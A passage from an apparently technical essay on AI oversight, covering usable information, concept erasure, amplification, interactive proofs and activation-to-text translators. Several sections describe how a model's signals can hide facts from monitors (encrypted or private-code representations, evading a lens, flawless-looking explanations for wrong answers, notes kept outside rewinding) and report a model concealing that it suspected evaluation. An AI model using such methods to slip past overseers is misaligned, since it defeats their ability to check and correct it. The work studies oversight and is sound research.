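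Xu and colleagues then tried attackers from other families. Predictors in the first family, V_A, average the attributes of everyone in the training set, weighting each person according to how far their features are from those of the new case. V_B contains two-layer neural networks, and V_C contains three-layer networks with a slightly different activation function. They trained features against each family and attacked each set of features with all three. They used three datasets: Adult, where the attribute was gender; German, where it was age; and Heritage, where it was one of 18 combinations of age and gender.

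Each attacker usually extracted the least information from features trained against its own family. In one case, training against V_A had evenly mixed the features of people with different attributes, but a two-layer network still recovered the attribute with an AUROC of 0.857, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

If information is hidden from one family of predictors, it is also hidden from any smaller family inside it that includes the predictor that always outputs the base rates. But V_A does not contain V_B, so hiding the information from V_A did not guarantee that it was hidden from V_B.

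These features are a harder test than most signals because they were trained to hide the attribute from one family of predictors. A model would be under this pressure only if its training involved the overseer, for example if developers penalised it whenever a monitor detected some fact. The monitor's later failure to detect that fact would be weak evidence that other readers would fail too.

### What linear erasure guarantees

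In *LEACE*, a paper on removing an attribute from a representation, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) call a representation guarded against a family of predictors if no member predicts the attribute better than the best constant prediction does. Under log loss, this means the representation has zero V-information about the attribute. They prove that a representation is guarded against linear predictors exactly when its average is the same for every value of the attribute.

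For a yes-or-no attribute, the proof starts from the score b + w·z that a linear predictor gives to a representation z. Log loss is a convex function of the score, so the average loss in each group is at least the loss at that group's average score. If both groups have the same average z, they also have the same average score, and no linear predictor can beat one that gives every input that score. If the averages differ, moving the weights slightly from the best constant predictor in the direction of the difference lowers the loss. In the exclusive-or example, the two groups have equal averages because each bit averages 1/2 whether the two bits match or differ.

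The LEACE method makes the averages equal while changing the representation as little as possible, measured by mean squared distance. For a yes-or-no attribute, it removes at most one direction from a space that may have hundreds. Belrose and colleagues used it to remove gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. Logistic regression then predicted gender no better than chance, while its accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%.

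Groups with equal averages can still differ in other ways. Suppose an activation is randomly +1 or −1 when the answer is "no", and +2 or −2 when it is "yes". Both averages are 0, so LEACE changes nothing and a linear predictor gets 0 bits. A predictor that can square the activation gets 1 bit.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, found that real representations contain a great deal of such information. For each of 85 pairs of attributes, they used LEACE to erase one attribute from four image models' representations of celebrity photographs. The table gives the range of average AUROCs across the four models.

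| Attacker | AUROC after erasure |
|---|---|
| Linear, on the data used to fit the eraser | 0.5 |
| Linear, on photographs of new people | 0.538–0.554 |
| Small neural network, on photographs of new people | 0.863–0.903 |

The first result holds by construction. The second is slightly higher because sample averages differ a little from population averages. Someone who tested only linear predictors would conclude that the attribute was almost gone, although a small network could still recover it well.

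### What a reader already knows

Erasure can also fail against linear predictors if they have additional information. Suppose X and Y are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and agree 80% of the time. Let Z = X − 0.6Y. The average of Z is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 when Y is 1, and also 0.2 when Y is 0, so a linear predictor with only Z gets 0 bits about Y. A linear predictor that also has X can recover Y exactly as (X − Z)/0.6. Given X, Z provides 0.72 bits about Y, which is all the uncertainty that X leaves.

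He and colleagues prove a general version of this for two correlated yes-or-no facts. If a representation keeps any linear information about the first fact, it cannot simultaneously hide the second from linear readers overall and among cases where the first fact is the same.

The same problem appears in hospital X-rays. The two facts were whether a patient had a collapsed lung and whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for it. The diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.886. After LEACE removed information about the tube, the best attacker without the diagnosis reached only 0.804, so the X-rays seemed to reveal nothing beyond the diagnosis. But an attacker who knew the diagnosis could still tell which patients with the same diagnosis had a tube, with an AUROC of 0.771. Testing V_O on the signal alone can therefore miss information that an overseer who has X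 could extract.

The erasure also lowered a linear predictor's AUROC for the diagnosis itself from 0.907 to 0.731, and a small network's only from 0.918 to 0.897. The information about the diagnosis was still there, but in a form that linear predictors could not use as well.

### Erasing for larger families

Some methods first apply a fixed nonlinear transformation, defined by a function called a kernel, and then erase the attribute linearly from the result. Belrose and colleagues note that erasers fitted with one kernel do not work well against predictors that use other kernels. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, attribute this to the fact that such methods protect only against attackers that are linear in the transformed space used for erasure.

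Akbari and colleagues tried to recover an erased attribute from BERT representations with several nonlinear predictors, and recorded the highest accuracy any of them reached. On three datasets, the best earlier erasers left this accuracy 8 to 14 percentage points above that of always guessing the attribute's most common value. Their own method brought it close to that baseline by minimising a statistic that is zero only when the representation and the attribute are independent.

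Even then, an attacker that nobody tried might succeed. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, point out that earlier nonlinear methods leave it unclear whether an attribute is gone or merely harder to recover. They prove that a new representation removes the attribute and nothing else if it is independent of the attribute and if a decoder can rebuild the original exactly from the new representation and the attribute. The proof assumes that the rest of the content is independent of the attribute, and training on a finite sample may not meet either condition.

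Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can hide an attribute from every nonlinear predictor without damaging the representation, unless someone knows in detail how the data was generated. They suspect that erasing an attribute is at least as hard as extracting it, which could be very hard if the representation contains the attribute in encrypted form.

### Building a signal for a known reader

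A designer who knows the reader's predictor family can instead make information easier for that family to use. *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (Dubois, Kiela and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a two-player game. Alice announces her predictor family V and the label Y she wants to predict. Bob then designs a representation Z, and Alice picks a predictor from V that fits her training examples.

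Bob has two goals. The first is to maximise I_V(Z → Y), so that some predictor in V does well. The second is to stop every predictor in V from distinguishing between examples with the same label, so that whichever one Alice picks also works on new examples. To measure progress on the second goal, Bob assigns arbitrary labels N within each class and calculates how much usable information Z provides about them. He then minimises

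−I_V(Z → Y) + β × I_V(Z → N),

where the second term is an average over classes and arbitrary labellings, and β sets its weight.

Dubois and colleagues tested the first goal on small photographs, using networks of different widths as the families. Bob did best when he designed the representation for the exact width of Alice's network. He did worst when he designed it for a much wider network, because Alice's network could not then separate the classes. Designing for a narrower network restricted the representation unnecessarily but did less harm. A designer who is unsure of a reader's abilities may therefore do better to underestimate them.

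They tested the second goal by looking for the predictor that fit the training examples but did worst on new ones. Its log loss was 1.41 when Bob used Alice's own family for the second term, 1.54 when he used a smaller family and 1.94 when he used a larger one. Without the second term, it was 8.61. In theory the larger family should work as well as Alice's own, but it is harder to estimate, and its results varied widely between runs.

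The second goal would also solve the problem of the truth reporter and the overseer simulator. The simulator may answer an easy question correctly and a hard one incorrectly even though both have the same true answer. If no predictor in V_O could treat those two questions differently, the simulator would not be in V_O, and labels on easy questions would be enough to train an honest reporter. But Bob would need true answers to the hard questions to build such a representation.

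### When a result carries over

A result for one family applies to another if the two predict nearly equally well. Suppose every predictor in either family has a counterpart in the other whose average log loss is at most ε bits higher. Then the families' V-entropies differ by at most ε bits. V-information is the difference between two V-entropies, so it differs between the families by at most 2ε bits, or by at most ε if both have the same V-entropy without the signal.

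ε can be large even when two predictors have similar designs. For example, adding a product term to a logistic predictor adds only one parameter, but ε between the two versions is a full bit on the exclusive-or. Researchers therefore have to compare the stand-in's predictions with the overseer's on the specific signal they are studying.

Without that comparison, zero usable information for V_O doesn't show that the information is absent. If a linear probe finds no information in a model's activations about whether the model recognises a test, a small network might still find some, as it did with the celebrity photographs.

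Conversely, a high figure for a proxy reader doesn't show that a person can use the signal. The network in that experiment read each attribute from a list of 768 numbers that would mean nothing to most people. People can easily read the Etsy listings in Frey and Ethayarajh's study, but the listings became clearly more informative only about the AI agent's choices, not people's.

Seeing a reader fail does not show which family of predictors to use. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* describes a system that is wrong half the time. Its V-information is 1 bit if the family contains the correct predictor, but 0 if the family contains only constant predictors.

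### A curve instead of a single number

One response is to calculate usable information for a series of families, each containing the one before, and report the whole curve. For example, suppose the signal is three bits and the answer is yes or no with equal probability. Each family contains every predictor that reads at most a certain number of the bits, with no limit on what it computes from them.

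| How the bits determine the answer | 1 bit read | 2 bits read | 3 bits read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each bit is a copy of the answer | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The answer is the majority of three random bits | 0.19 bits | 0.5 bits | 1 bit |
| The answer is "yes" if an odd number of the random bits are 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The mutual information is 1 bit in every row, but the rows differ in how much a reader loses by missing one bit. *Representational Acquisition Under Bounded Resources* (2026) proves that, for limited reading in general, usable information never falls when the reader is allowed to read more or the family of predictors grows.

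An error in estimating the overseer's ability matters little if the curve is flat near the estimate, because a slightly wrong family of predictors gives nearly the same answer. A single figure is unreliable if the curve is steep there, as it is between the linear predictors and the small network on the celebrity photographs.

Curves also help compare signals. Almudévar and Ortega show that two representations can differ in usable information for a limited family of predictors but not for a more capable one. If one signal is a reversible recoding of another, their curves may start far apart but must meet once the family contains every function. An overseer would prefer the signal whose curve rises earlier.

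When the overseer already has X, the usable information in a signal can fall as the family of predictors grows, so the loss with the signal and the loss without it should be plotted as separate curves against family size. If either measured loss rises by more than sampling error as the family grows, training has failed to find the best predictor in the larger family.

One person may have more time and another better tools, so human abilities do not fall along a single scale. When families of predictors do not contain one another, researchers can take the lowest loss that any of them achieves, which is the V-entropy of their union. Akbari and colleagues did much the same by reporting the most accurate of several attackers. For a human overseer, a more informative curve would vary something the overseer can change, such as the time allowed or the size of the assisting model.

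No measured curve of usable information can cover every possible predictor. For example, if a fact is encrypted with a private key, the curve stays at 0 until the family includes a predictor that has the key.

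## Explanations, proofs and decomposition as ways to reach more

So far the overseer has worked on the signal without help. But computation can create usable information, so another party can bring a fact within the overseer's reach by processing the signal first, as the model did when it computed an exclusive-or for a logistic overseer. What an overseer can reach therefore depends on the help it gets and on whether it has reason to trust that help.

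### Trusted and untrusted help

If the overseer, or someone it trusts, fixes a transformation t in advance, the output t(Z) is another signal, and I_{V_O}(t(Z) → Y | X) measures what it adds. The J++ lens (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*) is a tool of this kind. It uses a single linear map at each layer to read out concepts that a language model represents partway through its computation. Researchers calculate the map from derivatives of the model's computation, so the model does not choose it. A model could still learn to evade the lens if its training penalised what the lens shows.

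When the model itself writes a message M about the signal, however, V-information depends on the model's strategy for writing messages, because that strategy affects how M and Y vary together. An honest answer to a balanced yes-or-no question carries 1 bit, and so does an answer that is always false, but the overseer has to choose its predictor without knowing which strategy the model follows.

If the overseer wants a guarantee that holds for every strategy the model might use, an unchecked message is worth exactly 0 bits. The overseer can't count on any gain, because the model might write "yes" every time, and a constant message carries no information. It can avoid any loss by ignoring the message.

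### Amplified families

One source of trusted help is more copies of the overseer, as in iterated amplification. Let V_0 contain everything a person can do with the signal in a fixed time, say an hour. V_1 contains what the same person can do in an hour while consulting members of V_0, V_2 allows consulting members of V_1, and so on. A person can always choose to consult nobody, so each family contains the one before it and the V-entropy never rises from one stage to the next. The sequence reaches what the model can use about Y if, at some stage n that the overseer can afford,

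H_{V_n}(Y | X, Z) ≤ H_{V_M}(Y | X, Z).

At that stage the model's final lead is gone.

For example, let the signal be 1,024 random bits and the answer "yes" if an odd number of them are 1. A person has time only to combine two bits, or two answers from helpers. V_0 then covers 2 bits, V_1 covers 4, and V_9 covers all 1,024, using 1,023 copies of the person. An incomplete set of the bits gives no information about the answer. The usable information is therefore 0 at every stage up to V_8 and 1 bit at V_9, so measuring the first nine stages would show no progress.

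The example also assumes that no copy makes a mistake. If each copy gets its small task wrong 1% of the time, the errors accumulate until the final answer is no better than a coin toss. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, cite experiments in which teams had a similar problem. Each judge saw only one step of an argument, judgements of single steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

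The limit on n also matters, because without it a team could try all 2^256 keys of a private code, and the encrypted fact would count as accessible.

Christiano's closure under checking and transfer grows in a similar way, since each round builds on what earlier rounds reached. But the closure grows by adding facts, while amplification adds procedures for getting from a signal to an answer. The amplified families also have no equivalent of transfer. The closure counts any fact the overseer can check as accessible, even one that no team could find, such as the factors of a large number.

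### Universality

In 2019, Christiano tried to define an overseer that knows everything the model knows. *Towards formalizing universality* compares the beliefs of a question-answering system, such as an amplified team, with the beliefs one could reasonably ascribe to another computation. The team's beliefs are its answers. The computation's beliefs are harder to identify, so the definition covers every reasonable way of ascribing them. For instance, if a chess program makes a certain move, one can assume it is trying to win and infer what it must believe about the position.

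Christiano could not ask for the team to be more accurate about every quantity. Even someone who learns a true fact will usually move in the wrong direction on some other claim. He instead asked whom an outside judge would trust. Let E be the judge's expectations, E₁ the team's and E₂ the computation's. The team dominates the computation if, for every bounded quantity Q and every suitably simple property Φ of the two sets of beliefs,

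E[Q | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[Q] | Φ(E₁, E₂)].

If a team dominates a computation, and the judge hears that the team estimates 10 and the computation estimates 20, the judge expects about 10. A family of teams is universal if, for every computation, the assigned team dominates it. Christiano hoped that a team would need to be only slightly more powerful than the computation it oversees.

If the team dominates the computation on a yes-or-no question, the computation's probability does not change the judge's prediction once the judge has the team's probability. The judge therefore expects the team's log loss, in bits, to be no higher than the computation's, so the model should have no final lead on any question.

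The converse fails, because a team can have a lower average loss than the model without dominating it. Suppose the team knows the answers to nine in ten balanced questions and gives even odds on the rest, while the model knows only the answers to the rest. The team's average loss is 0.1 bits and the model's is 0.9, but any judge who hears both answers to one of the remaining questions should follow the model. Average losses can hide this, as they did with rare disasters.

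Universality also covers knowledge supported only by a track record. Suppose training finds a program that predicts past answers well, and the program reasons from premises such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". Even if a team has no independent argument for that premise, it can use the training data, if it has them, to check how well the premise predicts the data, come to believe it by Bayes' rule, and then follow the program's reasoning to its conclusions. This is harder if the program simulates a room atom by atom, because the team would also need a rule that connects the atoms to what the people in the room are thinking.

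The drawback is that universality depends on the judge. A universal team has to know every fact the judge knows, so Christiano can't consider a debate decided by Alice to be universal unless he believes that Alice knows everything he does. Nobody can test universality on a set of labelled examples. Christiano also thought that none of the practical schemes he listed was plausibly universal without additional mechanisms.

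### Checking an untrusted prover

The model itself can also help the overseer, if the overseer can check its work. Computer scientists study this as an interactive proof, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weak verifier of a claim. A good protocol is complete, meaning an honest prover can nearly always convince the verifier of a true claim, and sound, meaning no prover has more than a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false one.

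The main example in Zhang and colleagues is a conference schedule that a language model claims has no conflicts. The organiser first lists every requirement for the claim to be true, such as that Lee's keynote and Lee's panel do not overlap. The organiser then draws one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant records and times, and compares them with the originals. The organiser rejects the claim if any check fails. If there are J requirements and at least one fails, each check exposes the problem with probability at least 1/J, whatever the model outputs.

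This is sound, but random checking saves work only when a false claim has to be wrong in many places. With 100 requirements and a single conflict, the organiser needs 299 random checks to push the chance of a wrong acceptance below 5%, while going through the whole list takes only 100. If ten requirements fail, 29 random checks are enough.

Some claims can be turned into that form. Freivalds' test, which Zhang and colleagues also use, checks whether a matrix C is the product of A and B. The verifier picks a random list r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong, AB − C has a nonzero entry in some column j. Switching the j-th number in r between 0 and 1 changes the difference between A(Br) and Cr in that entry's row, so they can be equal for at most one of the two values. A wrong product therefore passes with probability at most 1/2, whatever error the model chose.

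Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns by the ordinary method takes about a billion steps, while testing a proposed product once takes about 3 million. Twenty tests take about 60 million steps and leave less than a one-in-a-million chance of accepting a wrong product. An overseer with time for 100 million steps could not multiply the matrices by the ordinary method, but it can get the product from a model it does not trust and test it.

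Classical theory assumes the verifier makes no mistakes, but Zhang and colleagues allow for a person who does. Suppose the person does each of these tests correctly with probability 0.9. In the worst case, a wrong product passes every test done incorrectly, so it passes each test with probability up to 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. The person then needs six passes instead of five to bring the chance of accepting a wrong product below 5%. But the person may also wrongly fail a correct product, and the chance of doing all six tests correctly is only 0.9⁶, or 53%. If the person does each test correctly 99% of the time, five passes are enough, and a correct product passes all five at least 95% of the time. Dividing a review into smaller checks can therefore help if people make far fewer mistakes on them.

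Zhang and colleagues prove that the error limit holds however the model adapts its answers and whenever the reviewer stops. Anyone applying the result has to supply figures for their own setting on how often a check misses a false claim and how often people carry out the check incorrectly. The only experiments used language models both to give the answers and to review them. Answers that the reviewing model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

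### Proofs that depend on human judgement

Unlike computing a matrix product, answering most oversight questions requires a person to judge something at some point in the computation. Theorists represent this judgement as an oracle, a function that the verifier can query but not inspect. Many classical results on interactive proofs fail for computations with oracles, and such computations cannot, in general, be verified efficiently.

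Debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers before a judge, avoids this problem by assuming that one of the models is truthful. An overseer who doubts every available model can't rely on that assumption. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) drops it, as did earlier work by Chen, Kalai and Xi. Both papers require the computation to be robust, meaning its result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. For example, if a question goes to many judges and 65% vote "yes", changing a tenth of the votes would not alter the majority.

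In the protocol of Guan and colleagues, the prover writes down a claimed oracle answer to every query and proves that the result follows from those answers. The verifier then checks a few of these answers, chosen at random, against the real oracle. If the result is wrong, more than a fraction ε of the claimed answers must be wrong. With ε at 10%, checking 29 answers detects a wrong result at least 95% of the time, however many queries the full computation makes.

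The verifier reads only scattered pieces of the prover's long proof, and a dishonest prover might adjust each piece to fit the earlier questions. The prover is a model running on the verifier's own computer, so the verifier can restore it to a saved state before each question, leaving it with no memory of the others. Cryptography can also force consistent answers, but only under unproven assumptions.

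As a demonstration, Guan and colleagues used as the oracle a classifier that guesses a handwritten digit from six visible pixels. The task was to determine whether most of a large number of these six-pixel samples support a given digit. At the largest size, direct evaluation took 67 million oracle queries. The verifier made about 76 queries and finished in an eighth of the time direct evaluation took, with an error limit of 2⁻⁴⁰. The prover took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation.

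The guarantee fails if the model can store notes somewhere the verifier does not rewind. Robustness is the more restrictive condition. Guan and colleagues motivate their work with a model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and reports which laws the company has broken. If a single email decides whether the company broke a particular law, a small change in the answers can change the result, and the theorem does not apply.

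The proof also treats the oracle's answers as correct by definition. In the diamond example, a protocol could establish that people would judge the footage to show a diamond, but not that a diamond is there.

### Certificates without understanding

Mathematics now provides cases of an overseer confirming a fact that it can't explain. In November 2026, a startup using an unreleased Anthropic model proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a problem about the limits of quantum speedups that had been open since 2009. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, wrote that he did not yet understand the proof but believed it, because other experts had gone through it and because it had a certificate in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

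The certificate can be long. According to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that Levent Alpöge obtained from Anthropic models comes with 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading them at one line per second without a break would take about 200 days. The overseer's family only has to include running the checker and reading the theorem's formal statement. The overseer needs to read the statement because it may not match the claim that people had in mind.

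Whether a theorem is true and why it is true are different targets, and a certificate brings only the first within reach. In October, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, some with Lean certificates. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz found that one of the proofs read like the work of someone on psychedelics. People had understood almost none of the proofs at the time, as Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

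*Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) reorganises the original argument into four steps and relates each to earlier mathematics. It gives weaker numerical bounds than the original in order to make the ideas clearer. The exposition lets other mathematicians use the reasons the theorem holds, though it adds nothing to the certificate's guarantee that it does.

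### Translating activations into text

Proof checkers cannot answer questions such as whether a model suspects it is being tested. For these questions, researchers have begun to translate activations into English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model. One turns an activation into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction.

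The descriptions became more informative over training. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't mention it, and other methods supported this finding. Automated auditors also did better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model when they had access to the descriptions.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or readable. If the second copy could rebuild every activation perfectly, the text would be a reversible recoding of the activation and would preserve all the mutual information in it. But the text could be in a private code, and a human reader would then get 0 bits from it.

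The translator is therefore neither a map that the overseer chose nor a prover whose claims it can check. Even so, it is becoming more urgent to improve and evaluate methods for inspecting activations because, as Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

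### Scoring explanations

Usable information can also help judge whether an explanation is good. The obvious score is I_V(R → Y | X), where R is the explanation, Y the answer and X the question. But a bad explanation can score very high by restating the answer, as *RORA* (2024) argues.

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, tried to correct for this. For each question they construct an empty explanation B that merely joins the question to the answer, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." The score is what the real explanation adds to the empty one:

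REV = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | R, B).

On a set of commonsense questions, two older accuracy-based scores were high for the empty explanations, but REV was low. All three were highest for explanations written by people.

The correction creates a new problem because B contains the answer. V-entropy is never negative here, so the score cannot exceed H_V(Y | B). If the evaluating model predicts the answer from B with probability 0.99, the average score for any set of explanations is at most 0.015 bits. High scores are possible only if the evaluating model often fails to find the answer in B.

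REV is also unsuited to oversight because its target is the answer that the explanation supports, whether or not that answer is true. A wrong answer can score well if its explanation offers new reasons for it. For this reason, Chen and colleagues recommend REV as a complement to accuracy.

An overseer would want Y to be the truth and to treat the model's answer A as already known. The score is then I_{V_O}(R → Y | X, A). Suppose a model answers balanced yes-or-no questions and is right 80% of the time, which leaves the overseer with a loss of 0.72 bits. An explanation that only restates the answer adds nothing, since the overseer already has it. If half of the wrong answers have explanations with a visible flaw, and no right answer does, the loss falls to 0.45 bits, so the explanations provide 0.27 bits. But if the model learned to write flawless-looking explanations for its wrong answers,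 the score would return to 0.

### Usable information under a safe protocol

These cases suggest a revised definition, which none of the papers above states in this form. Let a protocol π specify what the overseer asks, what it checks and what it then predicts, all within its abilities. Let L_π(P) be the overseer's expected log loss when the model follows strategy P, and let L_0 be the lowest loss it can achieve without the model's help. Any trusted signal counts as part of what the overseer already has. The protocol is safe to within ε if

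L_π(P) ≤ L_0 + ε for every strategy P.

What the overseer can reach is then the largest gain that an honest model can provide under a safe protocol:

A_ε = sup over safe π of [L_0 − L_π(honest)].

An honest model here is one that does what the protocol asks, using only what it can compute. A_ε is never negative, because ignoring the model is always a safe protocol.

The table applies this to balanced yes-or-no questions. In the last row, the model must prove its answer. An honest model always succeeds, no strategy gets a wrong answer accepted more than 1% of the time, and the overseer assigns even odds to yes and no if the proof fails.

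| What the overseer does | Gain from an honest model | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the model | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Puts 0.99 on the model's bare answer | 0.99 bits | 5.64 bits |
| Puts 0.52 on the model's bare answer | 0.06 bits | 0.06 bits |
| Puts 0.99 on an answer with an accepted proof | 0.99 bits | 0.06 bits |

An overseer who tolerates a loss of 0.06 bits gets almost nothing from bare answers and nearly everything from proofs.

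The soundness limit also helps with facts that have only one answer. A_ε and V-information are both 0 for these facts, but the limit caps the chance of accepting a false claim for each claim separately, without relying on a population of similar claims.

The drawback is that much of the definition cannot be tested by experiment. Researchers can measure an honest model's gain under a particular protocol, given true answers, and this is a lower bound on A_ε if the protocol is safe. But safety has to hold for every strategy a model might use, and a test covers only the strategies somebody tried. Zhang and colleagues ran two tests in which a model had to defend wrong answers, and the verifying model rejected most of them, but a more skilful deceiver might do better. A proof can cover all strategies, but only under assumptions such as a known rate of human error, which someone has to measure.

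The supremum is also a problem. If it covers every protocol that is in fact safe, it includes protocols that nobody could recognise as safe, which is a new form of the private key problem. Restricting it to protocols that the overseer has good reason to consider safe is closer to what "reach" means. Proving a theorem about protocols can then bring a fact within reach, even if the model and the overseer stay the same.

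Under this restriction, current tools for translating activations add nothing to A_ε, because nobody has established a limit on how misleading their output could be. This is harsh, since these tools have already exposed behaviour that models did not disclose. An overseer who can cross-check the output, as the auditors of Claude Opus 4.6 did, may reasonably use them before such a limit exists.
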